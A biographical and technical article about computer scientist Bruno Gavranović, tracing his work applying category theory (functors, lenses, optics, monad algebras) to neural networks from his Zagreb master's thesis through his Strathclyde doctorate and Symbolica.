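# Bruno Gavranović: career and research in category theory and deep learning

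## Studies in Zagreb and the move from machine learning to category theory

Bruno Gavranović is a computer scientist who uses category theory, the mathematics of composition, to describe and design neural networks. Gavranović studied computer science at the University of Zagreb from 2013 to 2019, with a semester in Madrid from September 2016 to February 2017, and began a doctorate at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow in 2019, according to Gavranović (2022), *Bruno Gavranovic CV*. In March 2024 Gavranović announced on a discussion server for category theorists that the doctoral thesis was finished. Slides from April 2024, Gavranović (2024), *Categorical Deep Learning*, list an affiliation with the AI company Symbolica, and the undated personal page *About* gives the job title there as principal scientist. That post has since ended, and by 2026 the web page of Paul Lessard, a former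 Symbolica colleague, listed Gavranović at the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE). Alongside work with that lab, Gavranović has developed TensorType, a software library for neural networks.

### Networks, arrows and functors

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. A cat detector, for example, might take a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, represented by 3,072 numbers, and output the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Until someone fixes the weights, the detector is a function of two inputs, $f: P \times A \to B$, where $P$ contains the possible weights, $A$ the photographs and $B$ the outputs. Researchers call this function the architecture. Choosing particular weights $p$ gives a function from photographs to probabilities.

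Training is the search for a good $p$. It starts from random weights and measures the error in the outputs as a single number called the loss. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from $A$ to $B$ and an arrow from $B$ to $C$ compose into an arrow from $A$ to $C$. Composition is associative, so brackets make no difference, and every object has an identity arrow that changes nothing when composed with another. Sets and the functions between them form a category. Any diagram of dots and arrows also generates a category, called the free category on the diagram. Its objects are the dots and its arrows are the paths through the diagram, including a path of length zero at each dot, which is the identity.

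A functor is a map from one category to another that preserves identities and composition, so it sends the composite $g \circ f$ to the composite of its results on $f$ and $g$. The master's thesis, Gavranović (2019), *Compositional Deep Learning*, illustrates this with an example adapted from the mathematicians Brendan Fong and David Spivak. A dot for "Beatle", a dot for "rock-and-roll instrument", and an arrow "played" from the first to the second describe the design of a database. A functor from this diagram into sets supplies the contents, which are four names, a list of instruments, and a table that sends George to lead guitar and Ringo to drums. The thesis applies the same construction to neural networks, except that the table is unknown and training has to find it.

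### From rebuilding networks to asking what they are

Gavranović studied at the Faculty of Electrical Engineering and Computing (FER) in Zagreb and belonged to TakeLab, a research group there. Jan Šnajder supervised both the 2016 bachelor's thesis, on deep learning for sentiment analysis, and the master's thesis. Šnajder also introduced Gavranović to machine learning and to Haskell, a functional programming language, according to the acknowledgements in the master's thesis.

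Much of the work in these years was programming, often to rebuild other people's networks. Gavranović reimplemented the Differentiable Neural Computer, a 2016 DeepMind design that connects a network to an external memory. Gavranović also built several generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator network produces images and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones, and lectured on GANs at a summer school in Petnica, Serbia. Another project dealt with synthetic gradients, a method in which small extra networks predict the gradient so that one part of a system can update before the true gradient reaches it.

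Between March 2017 and January 2018 Gavranović also wrote an automatic differentiation framework, software that computes the gradient of any function built from simple operations. For $z = xy + e^{x+3}$ at $x=3$, $y=4$, the program returns a value of about 415.4 and a derivative with respect to $x$ of about 407.4. It finds the derivative by turning the graph of the computation into another graph, so applying the same process again gives second derivatives without extra programming.

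On the personal page *About*, Gavranović writes in one line that trying to think more abstractly and precisely led to category theory. *Automatic differentiation*, the notes to the differentiation framework, gives more detail. Writing as bgavran, Gavranović sets out the standard recipe for training (run the network, compute gradients, pass them through an update rule, change the weights) and then doubts that it is fundamental. Synthetic gradients break the loop into smaller loops, some of which contain no gradient computation, and training still works. Update rules grew more elaborate until researchers began to train networks to do the updating. If every step can be replaced, the recipe can't be the first principle. An update of 12 April 2018 points readers to "a more elegant approach" in another code repository.

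By December 2018 the complaint had become technical. In a talk given from FER, *Compositional Deep Learning* (Gavranović, 2018), he traced the problem to the chain rule, $(g \circ f)'(x) = g'(f(x)) \cdot f'(x)$. The derivative of a composite is not simply a composite of derivatives, because the formula also needs the value $f(x)$. Conal Elliott's work, which the talk discusses, solves this by having each function return its value and its derivative together, since such pairs do compose. But Elliott's account leaves out learning. "Backprop as Functor", a categorical account of learning by Fong, Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras, combines the gradient and the update rule in one formula. Gavranović wanted to separate them, but his slide on how to do this gives the solution only as a question mark.

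Spivak's work supplied both the database picture and part of that account of learning. In his thesis acknowledgements, Gavranović thanks Spivak for answering many of his questions about categorical concepts, and Alexander Poddubny for guidance without which many of the constructions would have looked different. In July 2019 Gavranović joined a team led by Spivak at the Adjoint School in Oxford, a training programme in applied category theory.

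### CycleGAN as a category

The thesis rewrites an existing system, CycleGAN, which Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2017. CycleGAN translates between two collections of images that have no matched pairs, such as photographs of horses and photographs of zebras. One network, $f$, turns horses into zebras, and another, $g$, turns zebras into horses. Each collection also has a discriminator. Discriminators alone would let $f$ turn a horse into any convincing zebra, so CycleGAN also requires cycle consistency, which means that a horse turned into a zebra and back should be approximately the same horse, $g(f(a)) \approx a$, and likewise $f(g(b)) \approx b$ for zebras.

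Gavranović first sets the images aside, leaving a diagram with two dots, $A$ and $B$, and two arrows, $f: A \to B$ and $g: B \to A$. Its free category has infinitely many arrows, since $f$ and $g$ can be composed in alternation any number of times. Imposing the equations $g \circ f = id_A$ and $f \circ g = id_B$ leaves only four arrows: $f$, $g$ and the two identities. Gavranović calls the diagram with its equations a schema, a term from databases.

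Next come the networks. An architecture is a functor from the free category that sends each dot to a space of numbers (for images, one coordinate per pixel and colour) and sends $f$ and $g$ to parametric maps, meaning maps with an extra input for adjustable weights. Composing two parametric maps keeps the weights of both:

$$(g \circ f)((p,q),a) = g(q, f(p,a)).$$

Fixing every weight gives a second functor, which maps into sets and ordinary functions and is the system one can run. Each training step changes the weights and so replaces one functor with another, which is why Gavranović describes training as a search through a space of functors.

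The functors start from the free category, without the equations, because a functor must respect every equation in its source. Two randomly initialised networks run in sequence will almost never return their input, so Gavranović moves the equations into the loss. For each equation, he adds a term equal to the average absolute difference between its two sides over the data.

The mechanism is easier to see with single numbers in place of images. Let $f(a) = 2a$ and $g(b) = 0.6b$. The input 5 goes to 10 and comes back as 6, an error of 1. With $g(b) = 0.5b$, it comes back as 5 and the error is 0. Gradient descent can find that change. If $g(b) = wb$ and $f$ is fixed, the error is $|10w - 5|$, which near $w = 0.6$ grows by 10 for each unit of $w$. Moving $w$ downhill by 0.01 times that slope takes it from 0.6 to 0.5. In CycleGAN, both networks change at once and have far more weights, but training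 reduces the error in $g(f(a)) = a$ in the same way.

The full loss adds the discriminator terms for all the generators to the equation terms for all the equations, with a factor $\gamma$ to balance them. Gavranović argues that if the equation terms reach zero, the trained functor respects the equations and therefore determines a unique functor from the smaller category of four arrows. Strictly, that requires the two sides of each equation to agree everywhere, but the loss compares them only on the data. The result is therefore guaranteed only for the data and whatever the networks make from it (the thesis defines such a restriction). It extends to the generated images because if $f(g(b)) = b$ for every zebra photograph in the collection, then $g(f(g(b))) = g(b)$, so the generated horses are also unchanged when turned into zebras and back.

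The equations also do not determine the right translation. For example, the pair $f(a) = 3a$ and $g(b) = b/3$ has an error of zero too. CycleGAN's discriminators narrow the choice by pushing each network's outputs to resemble the target collection. The thesis does not describe the discriminators in terms of category theory, and Gavranović calls a categorical account of adversarial training an open problem.

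### Circles, faces and glasses

For a new application, Gavranović kept CycleGAN's schema but changed what its dots stand for. Let $A$ be images of faces, $B$ images of glasses, and $AB$ images of faces wearing glasses. A network $d$ separates an image in $AB$ into a face and a pair of glasses, and a network $c$ combines a face and glasses into one image. The two equations now require $c$ and $d$ to undo each other. Gavranović named this the product task because $AB$ should behave like the set of all pairs of a face and some glasses. Only the choice of data expresses that idea, because the schema cannot. In one sense, then, the new system is CycleGAN with different pictures, as Gavranović acknowledges in the thesis. He also sets aside the problem that dark lenses hide the eyes, so no network can recover their original colour.

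In the thesis, Gavranović tested the task on three kinds of data. The simplest was a set of 32 by 32 pixel images that he generated himself: coloured circles, coloured stripes, and circles on top of stripes. Both networks had a bottleneck of six numbers, just enough to encode two colours. They solved the task quickly, though some colours came out slightly wrong and Gavranović did not investigate why. As with $3a$ and $b/3$, the equations would have let the networks encode each colour as a different one, provided that they decoded it again, so Gavranović added a loss term from Zhu and colleagues to keep the colours unchanged.

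Gavranović used CelebA, a public collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, as the realistic test. Each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, and he used the eyeglasses label to split the collection in two. No set of pictures of glasses alone was available, so he used a latent vector, a list of 100 random numbers, to represent what a face without glasses lacks. Limited computing power again restricted the images to 32 by 32 pixels. He set $\gamma$ to 20, which gives the equations more weight in the loss, and updated the discriminators 50 times for each generator update over the first 50 steps, then five times.

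The trained network added glasses at a plausible size and angle, even on faces photographed from the side. Changing the latent vector changed the glasses, and the same vector produced similar glasses on different people. The network removed glasses less cleanly, sometimes leaving a faint outline of the frames. The added glasses varied little and the images lost some quality, which Gavranović attributed to the choice of architecture.

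These judgements were made by eye. The conference paper drawn from the thesis, Gavranović (2020), *Learning Functors using Gradient Descent*, measures performance only by visual inspection and the training losses, and describes training as "quite unstable". Neither the thesis nor the paper compares the results with another image-editing method. The faces show that two equations and unpaired data can be enough to train such a system at low resolution, but not that it does better than a system designed without category theory.

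The thesis reports that its last experiment was unsuccessful. It used StyleGAN, a large GAN whose generator turns 512 numbers into a realistic face of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Gavranović took a trained copy, sorted its random outputs by hand into 356 with glasses and 1,576 without, and trained the small networks $c$ and $d$ on the lists of numbers behind the pictures. Because the generator already produced realistic faces, $c$ and $d$ would only have to handle the glasses. He tried many architectures and settings, with between a few thousand and about half a million weights, but the models either preserved the face or handled the glasses, never both. Gavranović suggests that the equations may not provide enough guidance by themselves, that relations between images may not carry over to the numbers behind them, or that he may not have found the right settings. The experiment does not distinguish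 between these explanations.

The thesis won a special award from the university's rector and the Stanko Turk award for computer science theses. Gavranović presented the work at the Applied Category Theory conference in 2019, and the reading list bgavran (2020), *Category Theory ∩ Machine Learning* lists the thesis as the longer version of the paper. Gavranović describes the category theory in the thesis as elementary and says that its full benefits are yet to come. The thesis tries only two schemas, those of a plain GAN and CycleGAN, both of which are existing systems.

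Gavranović did not stop programming immediately. A Haskell project with the same title as the thesis (bgavran, *Compositional Deep Learning*) was an attempt to rebuild neural networks from categorical parts. Gavranović also began a companion library in Idris, a language whose compiler can check the shapes of arrays before a program runs. According to a note of May 2020, the Haskell code had become inactive because Gavranović had turned to the theory with collaborators, though building working networks from first principles was still the main goal.

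## Doctoral research at the University of Strathclyde

Most of the collaborators in that turn to theory were at Strathclyde. In 2019 Gavranović joined the university's Mathematically Structured Programming group, which uses category theory and type theory to study programs. According to the university's record of his thesis, Gavranovic (2024), *Fundamental components of deep learning*, his supervisors were Neil Ghani and George Weir, and the date of the award was 7 March 2024. The EPSRC, a UK research council, funded the work.

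Gavranović mentions not having trained as a mathematician in the acknowledgements of the thesis, *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024). Brendan Fong introduced Gavranović to Ghani, the main advisor, who lectured on category theory and on writing. Jules Hedges became an informal second supervisor, and Conor McBride taught Gavranović how to think with types.

Gavranović worked on gradient-based learning with Ghani, Geoffrey Cruttwell of Mount Allison University in Canada, and Paul Wilson and Fabio Zanasi of University College London. Gavranović also worked with Hedges, Matteo Capucci and Eigil Fjeldgren Rischel, all in the Strathclyde group, on categorical cybernetics, a common theory of systems controlled by something else. Hedges and Capucci also co-wrote "Fibre optics" (2021), an attempt to find one definition that covers several rival models of two-way processes.

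Wilson and Gavranović surveyed the wider field with Dan Shiebler in *Category Theory in Machine Learning* (Shiebler, Gavranović and Wilson, 2021). In their slides for the survey, they divide the field into gradient-based methods, probability, and learning that respects transformations of the data. They also compare machine learning to alchemy, arguing that researchers understand individual components very well but combinations of them poorly, and that a different random seed or rounding rule can dramatically change a system's performance.

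### The missing training pair

Gavranović's doctoral project grew out of some problems in "Backprop as Functor" that he pointed out to David Spivak, one of its authors, in late spring 2018. Spivak agreed and suggested that fixing them might make a good summer project. In the conclusion of his thesis, Gavranović remembers thinking, "There is no way this takes that long."

The paper addresses the lack of training targets for a network's earlier layers. For example, a two-layer network might compute $y = px$ and $z = qy$, with input $x = 2$ and weights $p = 3$ and $q = 1$, so that $y$ and $z$ are both 6. If $z$ should have been 10, the second layer has a training pair, with input 6 and target 10. The first layer has an input, 2, but no target, because the data contain no correct value for $y$.

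Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017), in *Backprop as Functor*, fill the gap with what they call a request function. Their learner from $A$ to $B$ has a set $P$ of parameters and three functions:

$$I: P \times A \to B, \qquad U: P \times A \times B \to P, \qquad r: P \times A \times B \to A.$$

$I$ computes the output, $U$ updates the parameters from a training pair, and $r$ returns a request, the input that would have brought the output closer to its target. The learner upstream uses that request as its own target. When the error is half the squared difference, the request is the current input minus the gradient of the error with respect to it. In the example, the gradient with respect to $y$ is $q(z - 10) = -4$, so the second layer's request is $6 - (-4) = 10$, and the first layer can train on the pair $(2, 10)$.

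Their main theorem is that gradient descent respects composition. Turning each layer into a learner and then joining the learners gives the same result as joining the layers first and turning the whole into a learner.

The theorem requires a condition on the error function $e(x, y)$: for each fixed $x_0$, the slope $\partial e / \partial x\,(x_0, y)$ must determine $y$. Differentiation produces a rate of change, but a request has to be a value, so the authors invert the slope to convert one into the other. For half the squared difference, the slope is $x_0 - y$, from which $y$ can be recovered. For the absolute difference $|x_0 - y|$, the slope is 1 or −1 whatever the distance, so it has no inverse. Gavranović objects in the thesis that this condition excludes loss functions people use, including the absolute difference, and that nothing in machine learning practice requires it.

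Fong and colleagues also made a mistake. They count two parametrised functions as the same if relabelling the parameters turns one into the other, but gradient descent depends on the labels. For the single layer $y = px$ with $p = 3$, one gradient descent step of size 0.01 on the training pair $(2, 10)$ moves the output from 6 to 6.16. If the same layer is written as $y = 2p'x$ with $p' = 1.5$, a step of the same size moves the output to 6.64. So the functor in the theorem isn't well defined on functions counted as the same in this way.

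### Para, lenses and the chain rule

*Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) builds learners from two simpler constructions. One is Para, the category of parametric maps from the master's thesis, in which a map from $A$ to $B$ is a pair $(P, f)$ with $f: P \times A \to B$, and a composite keeps both sets of weights. Para also has reparametrisations, which use a function $\alpha: Q \to P$ to replace $f(p, a)$ with $f(\alpha(q), a)$. If $\alpha$ copies one number into two places, two parts of a network share a weight. The paper tracks such changes explicitly instead of treating the two versions as equal, which avoids the mistake about relabelling.

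The other construction is the lens. A lens from $(A, A')$ to $(B, B')$ is a pair of functions

$$f: A \to B, \qquad f^*: A \times B' \to A',$$

where $A'$ and $B'$ contain changes to elements of $A$ and $B$. The forward map $f$ computes an output. The backward map $f^*$ takes the original input and a change wanted in the output, and returns a change in the input. Following $(f, f^*)$ by $(g, g^*)$ gives the forward map $g(f(a))$ and the backward map

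$$(a, c') \mapsto f^*\big(a,\; g^*(f(a), c')\big).$$

Now let every backward map multiply by a derivative, so that $f^*(a, b') = f'(a) \cdot b'$ and likewise for $g$. The composite backward map becomes $f'(a) \cdot g'(f(a)) \cdot c'$, which is the chain rule. With several inputs and outputs, the transposed matrix of partial derivatives replaces $f'(a)$.

The rule for composing lenses supplies the extra value $f(a)$ that had troubled Gavranović in the 2018 talk. The map that sends each function to the lens made from it and its derivative is a functor.

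A parametric lens combines the two constructions. Its backward map returns a change for the weights as well as for the input. In the example the backward maps of the two layers are

$$(p, x, y') \mapsto (x y',\; p y'), \qquad (q, y, z') \mapsto (y z',\; q z').$$

The loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12 (6 - 10)^2 = 8$, and its gradient at the output is −4. The second layer's backward map turns −4 into a gradient of $6 \times (-4) = -24$ for $q$, and passes $1 \times (-4) = -4$ back to the first layer. The first layer's backward map then gives gradients of $2 \times (-4) = -8$ for $p$ and $3 \times (-4) = -12$ for the input. A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.01 gives $q = 1.24$ and $p = 3.08$. The output is now $1.24 \times 3.08 \times 2$, or about 7.64, and the loss has fallen from 8 to about 2.8.

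Fong and colleagues' version would give the same two updates, but it would pass the value 10 between the layers, where this one passes the change −4. Because the change doesn't have to be converted into a value, the slope needs no inverse, and the condition on the error function is no longer needed.

### Loss, learning rate and optimiser as separate parts

The 2021 paper also makes the separation Gavranović had wanted in 2018, by representing the network, the loss, the learning rate and the update rule each as a lens or a parametric lens.

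The loss is a parametric map from outputs to numbers whose parameter is the correct answer, so it composes with the network like another layer. The learning rate is a lens that comes after the loss. It takes the loss as input and returns a constant, −0.01 in the example, and the backward maps multiply the derivatives by that constant. The resulting changes, 0.24 and 0.08, are added to the weights.

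The optimiser adds them to the weights. Plain gradient descent is a lens with forward map $p \mapsto p$ and backward map $(p, p') \mapsto p + p'$, attached to the network's weights as a reparametrisation. The forward map does nothing here, but the paper uses Nesterov momentum to show why it is needed. This optimiser stores the previous update $s$ and computes the gradient a little ahead of the current weights, at $p + \gamma s$ for some fixed $\gamma$. Its forward map is this shift. Cruttwell and colleagues also give lenses for the optimisers Adagrad and Adam.

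Because the parts are separate, they can also be rearranged. The backward pass above produced a gradient of −12 for the input, which ordinary training discards. If the optimiser is attached to the input instead of the weights, $x$ moves from 2 to 2.12 while $p$ and $q$ stay fixed. When the network is a trained image classifier, the input is a photograph of a landscape and the label is "cat", this arrangement gradually makes the landscape look more like what the network classifies as a cat. Researchers call this deep dreaming. The paper presents it as the ordinary training diagram with one piece moved.

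The values do not have to be real numbers either. Wilson and Zanasi had earlier trained Boolean circuits, where every weight is 0 or 1 and addition is exclusive or. For example, a circuit might output 1 only when its weight and input are both 1. With weight 0, input 1 and target 1, the output is 0 and the error is $0 + 1 = 1$. The backward map multiplies the error by the input, so the weight changes by 1 and becomes $0 + 1 = 1$, and the circuit then outputs the target. Polynomials over the field with two elements have a reverse derivative that obeys the same rules as the one from calculus, so the same composite of lenses describes both cases. "Backprop as Functor", by contrast, covers only smooth functions and basic gradient descent.

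The authors also wrote a small Python library in which a layer is a composite of lenses and one operator joins two layers. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a network built with the library reached accuracy comparable to that of the same network in Keras, a mainstream framework. This is good evidence that the library computes gradients correctly, but since the two networks were intentionally the same, it is not evidence that the approach produces better networks. A later paper, *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (2024), restates the framework with the same components.

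### Games

In 2016 Ghani and Hedges, with Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn, had proposed compositional game theory, which builds large games by joining small ones called open games. Information in an open game flows both forward and backward. For example, a seller names a price, and a buyer who values the item at 10 decides whether to pay it. The price goes forward to the buyer and the payment goes back to the seller, who receives 8 if the price was 8 and nothing if it was 12. The seller's strategy corresponds to the weights of a neural network.

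Fong and colleagues had already noticed that their request function resembles the backward part of an open game. In *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021) develop this resemblance into a framework for processes that exchange information in both directions with an environment and a controller. For a neural network the controller is an optimiser such as gradient descent, and for a game it is the players. Operations also carry over from networks to games, so the reparametrisation that makes two layers share a weight makes two players share a strategy.

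Learning and playing differ despite their shared structure. In the seller's game a payoff flows back, while in a network it is a rate of change. Game theorists look for an equilibrium directly, whereas gradient descent moves towards one in small steps. Cruttwell and colleagues leave the precise link to future work, and the thesis does not complete it. Gavranović's model of derivatives assumes that the space of rates of change at a point is interchangeable with the space of small movements from that point, an assumption that cannot be stated in game theory.

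### What the doctoral thesis builds

By September 2023 Gavranović was presenting the thesis material in seminars while still affiliated with Strathclyde. The abstract of one talk, Gavranović (2023), *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning*, describes "two main conceptual components" of neural networks, which are the parameters and bidirectionality discussed above. The first half of the thesis generalises the mathematics of each, and the second half applies it to backpropagation, architectures and supervised learning.

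For parameters, Gavranović uses actegories, in which one category acts on another, so that weights no longer have to be the same sort of thing as data. For bidirectionality the thesis replaces lenses with weighted optics. A simple optic consists of two maps,

$$X \to M \times Y, \qquad M \times Y' \to X',$$

where $M$ is whatever the forward pass stores for the backward pass. In a lens $M$ is always the input $X$, and that has a cost. The backward map of the composite in the example starts from $x = 2$ and has to run the first layer again to recover $y = 6$. Programmers do this deliberately when memory is short and call it gradient checkpointing. If memory is plentiful they store the 6. Composing lenses corresponds to recomputing, Gavranović argues, and composing optics to storing, so the choice between saving time and saving memory shows up in the mathematics.

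The thesis contains a theorem and a conjecture about differentiation. The theorem concerns lenses whose backward maps preserve the addition of changes. Gavranović proves that sending a category to its category of such lenses is a functor. He then defines differentiation as a map from a category to its category of such lenses that leaves every forward map unchanged. The definition includes the chain rule, because the map preserves composition. Five of the seven usual axioms for reverse derivatives follow from this definition. Cruttwell and colleagues had not needed the other two, which concern higher derivatives, for training.

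Gavranović conjectured that weighted optics describe both what differentiation computes and how a computer carries it out, but he did not have time to prove this fully. His proofs use lenses, so they cover only the version of differentiation that recomputes intermediate values, not the version that stores them, which is standard in practice.

The chapters on architectures and supervised learning cover recurrent, graph and transformer networks. They also give a categorical account of adversarial training, which the master's thesis lacked. Gavranović treats a GAN as one parametric map that runs the same discriminator on a generated image and a real one. The optimiser moves the generator's weights down the gradient and the discriminator's weights up it. The "labels" are always 1 for the generated image and −1 for the real one, so the discriminator learns to score generated images high and real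 ones low, while the generator learns to lower the scores of its images. This gives the update rule of the Wasserstein GAN, a well-known variant. The construction works because that variant's loss is a simple subtraction, and Gavranović leaves the original GAN's loss to later work.

Gavranović wants the framework to be prescriptive as well as descriptive, so that a programmer with a sufficiently expressive language could implement networks directly from the definitions. The Python library makes this believable for the lens version. But the thesis has no chapter of experiments, and it does not test whether software written from these definitions would be faster or more reliable, or would lead anyone to a better architecture. Gavranović acknowledges in the introduction that category theory can describe much of the structure that deep learning already has, but "hasn't quite justified itself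 with many new insights".

Crescenzi (2024) is more hopeful in *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning*, a survey thesis from Italy, calling the combination promising enough to challenge established tools. Zanasi advised Crescenzi, so this opinion is not fully independent.

Some of the framework's limits are mathematical. Besides the assumption that blocks the link to games, Gavranović assumes that the changes at any point of a space form a copy of the space itself, which is true of lists of numbers but false on a curved surface such as a sphere. The framework also applies only where information can be copied and deleted freely, which rules out probabilistic and quantum systems. Gavranović expected dependent types, which are types that depend on values, to simplify much of the theory, and named them as a direction for later research.

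### A bet on abstraction

In *Research philosophy*, an undated page from the doctoral years, Gavranović wants to understand the principles of intelligence, a much larger aim than a theory of backpropagation. The page describes this goal and the method as intertwined. In Gavranović's view, intelligence is a matter of how we structure our thoughts, so understanding it first requires a better way to structure them, and category theory is a tool for that. Gavranović calls the research a bet that progress on intelligence and consciousness needs the study of abstraction itself.

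The page gives almost no argument for the bet. Gavranović admits that it is a strong claim that needs explaining, and hopes to write an explanation eventually. The question of understanding intelligence might itself be "nonsensical or ill-phrased", in which case Gavranović would count finding better questions as progress.

The theorems in the thesis are about composing functions and derivatives, and they would hold even if intelligence had nothing to do with abstraction. One can therefore accept everything in it and still reject the bet. Gavranović presents the doctoral work more modestly, as the concrete part of the plan, where progress is measurable. Most of the work was still theory when the page was written, and Gavranović planned to start writing code next.

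## Symbolica and the categorical deep learning programme

After his doctorate, Gavranović pursued the same ideas with a team and funding at Symbolica, a company founded in about 2022 by George Morgan, a former senior engineer on Tesla's self-driving software. When the company announced its plans in April 2024, Baez (2024), in *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists*, wrote on a mathematics blog that the investor Vinod Khosla had given Morgan $2 million to prove that category theory could help machine learning. Gavranović and Paul Lessard, research leads at Symbolica, posted a joint correction under the article. They wrote that the $2 million seed round was for work on symbolic reasoning, and that the original plan was to use hypergraph rewriting. A hypergraph is a network in which one link can join any number of points, and a rewriting rule replaces one small pattern of links with another.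 The company hoped that this would make learning more efficient, but the approach proved unviable.

According to the same statement, Symbolica had turned to categorical deep learning about five months earlier, around November 2023. Gavranović had just finished the doctoral thesis, and Symbolica reorganised much of its work around this research, which Gavranović directed as principal scientist. A $31 million funding round followed. Gavranović and Lessard wrote that the investors had responded both to progress on the theory and to separate work by Symbolica's engineers, who were building a model for text. Unlike GPT-style models, it did not generate each word from the words before it.

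Lessard, previously a postdoctoral researcher in category theory at Macquarie University, worked at Symbolica from August 2023 to October 2025. Lessard says the researchers who put together the two-part programme behind the $31 million had three leaders (Lessard, Gavranović and John Wilmes), but does not say what each of them did. Wilmes has since moved to GitHub.

Morgan, the chief executive, told VentureBeat that an architecture with reasoning built in would need much less data, so Symbolica could build much smaller models. He also promised models whose workings people could interpret. Symbolica had not yet released a model that could confirm these forecasts.

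### From symmetry to lists

*Position* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024) set out the theory at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna. Andrew Dudzik of Google DeepMind shared first authorship with Gavranović and Lessard, and the other authors, Tamara von Glehn, João Araújo and Petar Veličković, were also at DeepMind. Veličković had co-written a 2021 account of geometric deep learning, which derives network layers from the symmetries of their data. The 2024 paper is an attempt to extend that method to data and computations that have no such symmetry.

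Gavranović and colleagues want one theory that covers both the constraints a neural network must satisfy and the operations it performs. Geometric deep learning is good at describing the constraints, and software libraries such as PyTorch are good at describing the operations, but it is hard to tell from a program which constraints the network satisfies.

The simplest constraint is equivariance: transforming the input and then applying a map gives the same result as applying the map and then transforming the output. Take a picture with two pixels and the layer

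$$f(a,b) = (2a+b,\; a+2b).$$

It sends $(1,3)$ to $(5,7)$. Swap the input pixels and it sends $(3,1)$ to $(7,5)$, which is the first answer swapped. A general linear layer on two pixels has four weights, $f(a,b) = (w_1a + w_2b,\; w_3a + w_4b)$. Requiring that a swap of the input always swaps the output forces $w_1 = w_4$ and $w_2 = w_3$, so only two weights are left to learn. For a longer row of pixels, the same requirement with shifts in place of swaps gives the convolutional layer, the standard component of image networks. (The appendix also covers invariance, where a swap must leave the output unchanged, and concludes that the two output pixels must then be equal. That is a slip, since $(a+b,\; 5a+5b)$ is invariant too.)

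To get beyond symmetries, the authors first restate them in terms of monads. A monad is a functor $M$ from a category to itself with two maps for every object $X$,

$$\eta: X \to M(X), \qquad \mu: M(M(X)) \to M(X).$$

Both must be natural, meaning that applying them before or after any map $X \to Y$ gives the same result. Roughly, $\eta$ wraps a value and $\mu$ merges two layers of wrapping into one. The monad laws require that wrapping and then merging changes nothing, and that merging three layers gives the same result in either order.

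Now let $G$ be a group, a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo. For the two pixels it contains $s$, the swap, and $e$, which does nothing, with $ss = e$. Put $M(X) = G \times X$, $\eta(x) = (e,x)$ and $\mu(g,(h,x)) = (gh,x)$. An element such as $(s,(1,3))$ is an instruction to swap $(1,3)$ that nobody has carried out yet. An algebra for the monad carries it out. It is a set $A$ with a map $\alpha: G \times A \to A$ that satisfies

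$$\alpha(e,x) = x, \qquad \alpha(g,\alpha(h,x)) = \alpha(gh,x),$$

and that is exactly what mathematicians mean by an action of the group on $A$. A homomorphism from this algebra to another one, $(B,\beta)$, is a map $f$ with $f(\alpha(g,x)) = \beta(g,f(x))$. This equation is equivariance again.

The restatement becomes useful when $G \times X$ is replaced by a functor unrelated to groups. Adding an element to the front of a list is not a symmetry, because the list gets longer. Many steps in an algorithm also destroy information, so no group can contain them. Lists can instead be described with the functor $F(X) = 1 + A \times X$. An element of $F(X)$ is either a single dummy value or a pair of an element of $A$ and an element of $X$. An algebra of a functor needs only a map $F(X) \to X$, which doesn't have to satisfy any equations. Lists form one algebra of $F$, whose map sends the dummy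 value to the empty list and a pair $(a, x)$ to the list $x$ with $a$ added at the front. The real numbers form another, whose map sends the dummy value to the starting value 0 and a pair $(a, h)$ of a list element and a running value to $a + 0.5h$.

A homomorphism from the lists to the numbers has to satisfy

$$f([\,]) = 0, \qquad f(a \text{ followed by } t) = a + 0.5\,f(t).$$

Only one function does. Programmers call it a fold, and for $[1,2,3]$ it works from the right:

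$$3 + 0.5\times 0 = 3, \qquad 2 + 0.5\times 3 = 3.5, \qquad 1 + 0.5\times 3.5 = 2.75.$$

Binary trees with values at their leaves come from the functor $A + X^2$. If a leaf keeps its value and a branching point combines its left and right results as $x + 0.5y$, the tree $(1,(2,3))$ also gives 2.75, but $((1,2),3)$ gives 3.5 because the fold follows the shape of the tree.

### One weight, used many times

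With an adjustable weight $w$ in place of 0.5, the fold of $[1,2,3]$ becomes $1 + 2w + 3w^2$. A recurrent neural network is a fold like this, with a more complicated step. It goes through a sequence one element at a time, updating a running state, and uses the same weights at every position, so the number of weights doesn't depend on the length of the sequence.

Para, the category of parametric maps from Gavranović's earlier work, would by default give each step its own weight. The result would be $1 + 2w_1 + 3w_1w_2$ (a third weight multiplies the starting 0 and disappears). Using the same number for both weights ties them. At $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$, the gradients with respect to the separate weights are 3.5 and 1.5, and the gradient with respect to the tied weight is their sum, 5.

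Gavranović and colleagues give a reason for weight tying, which engineers have used for decades without category theory. They move the definition of an algebra into Para and relax its equations, so that the two sides may differ by a change of parameters. They prove that any such relaxed algebra of a monad comes with a map that copies its weights and a map that discards them, so weight tying follows from the definition.

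Reversing the arrow gives coalgebras, maps $X \to F(X)$, which describe processes that can run forever. For example, a machine in state $h$ might output $2h$ and move to state $0.5h$. Starting from state 1, it outputs 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, with the whole infinite sequence determined by two weights, 2 and 0.5. A recurrent network that reads an input and produces an output at every step is also a coalgebra. The authors describe it as a learnable version of a Mealy machine, a type of automaton from the 1950s.

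The authors credit the link between folds and recurrent networks to Chris Olah, who suggested it in a 2015 blog post in the language of functional programming. They contribute a general definition that covers both this case and the symmetries, and it works mathematically for the examples they work out. They would also like a general theorem that matches every relaxed algebra of a functor (a single cell) with one for a monad (the network it unrolls into), but this is still a conjecture in an appendix.

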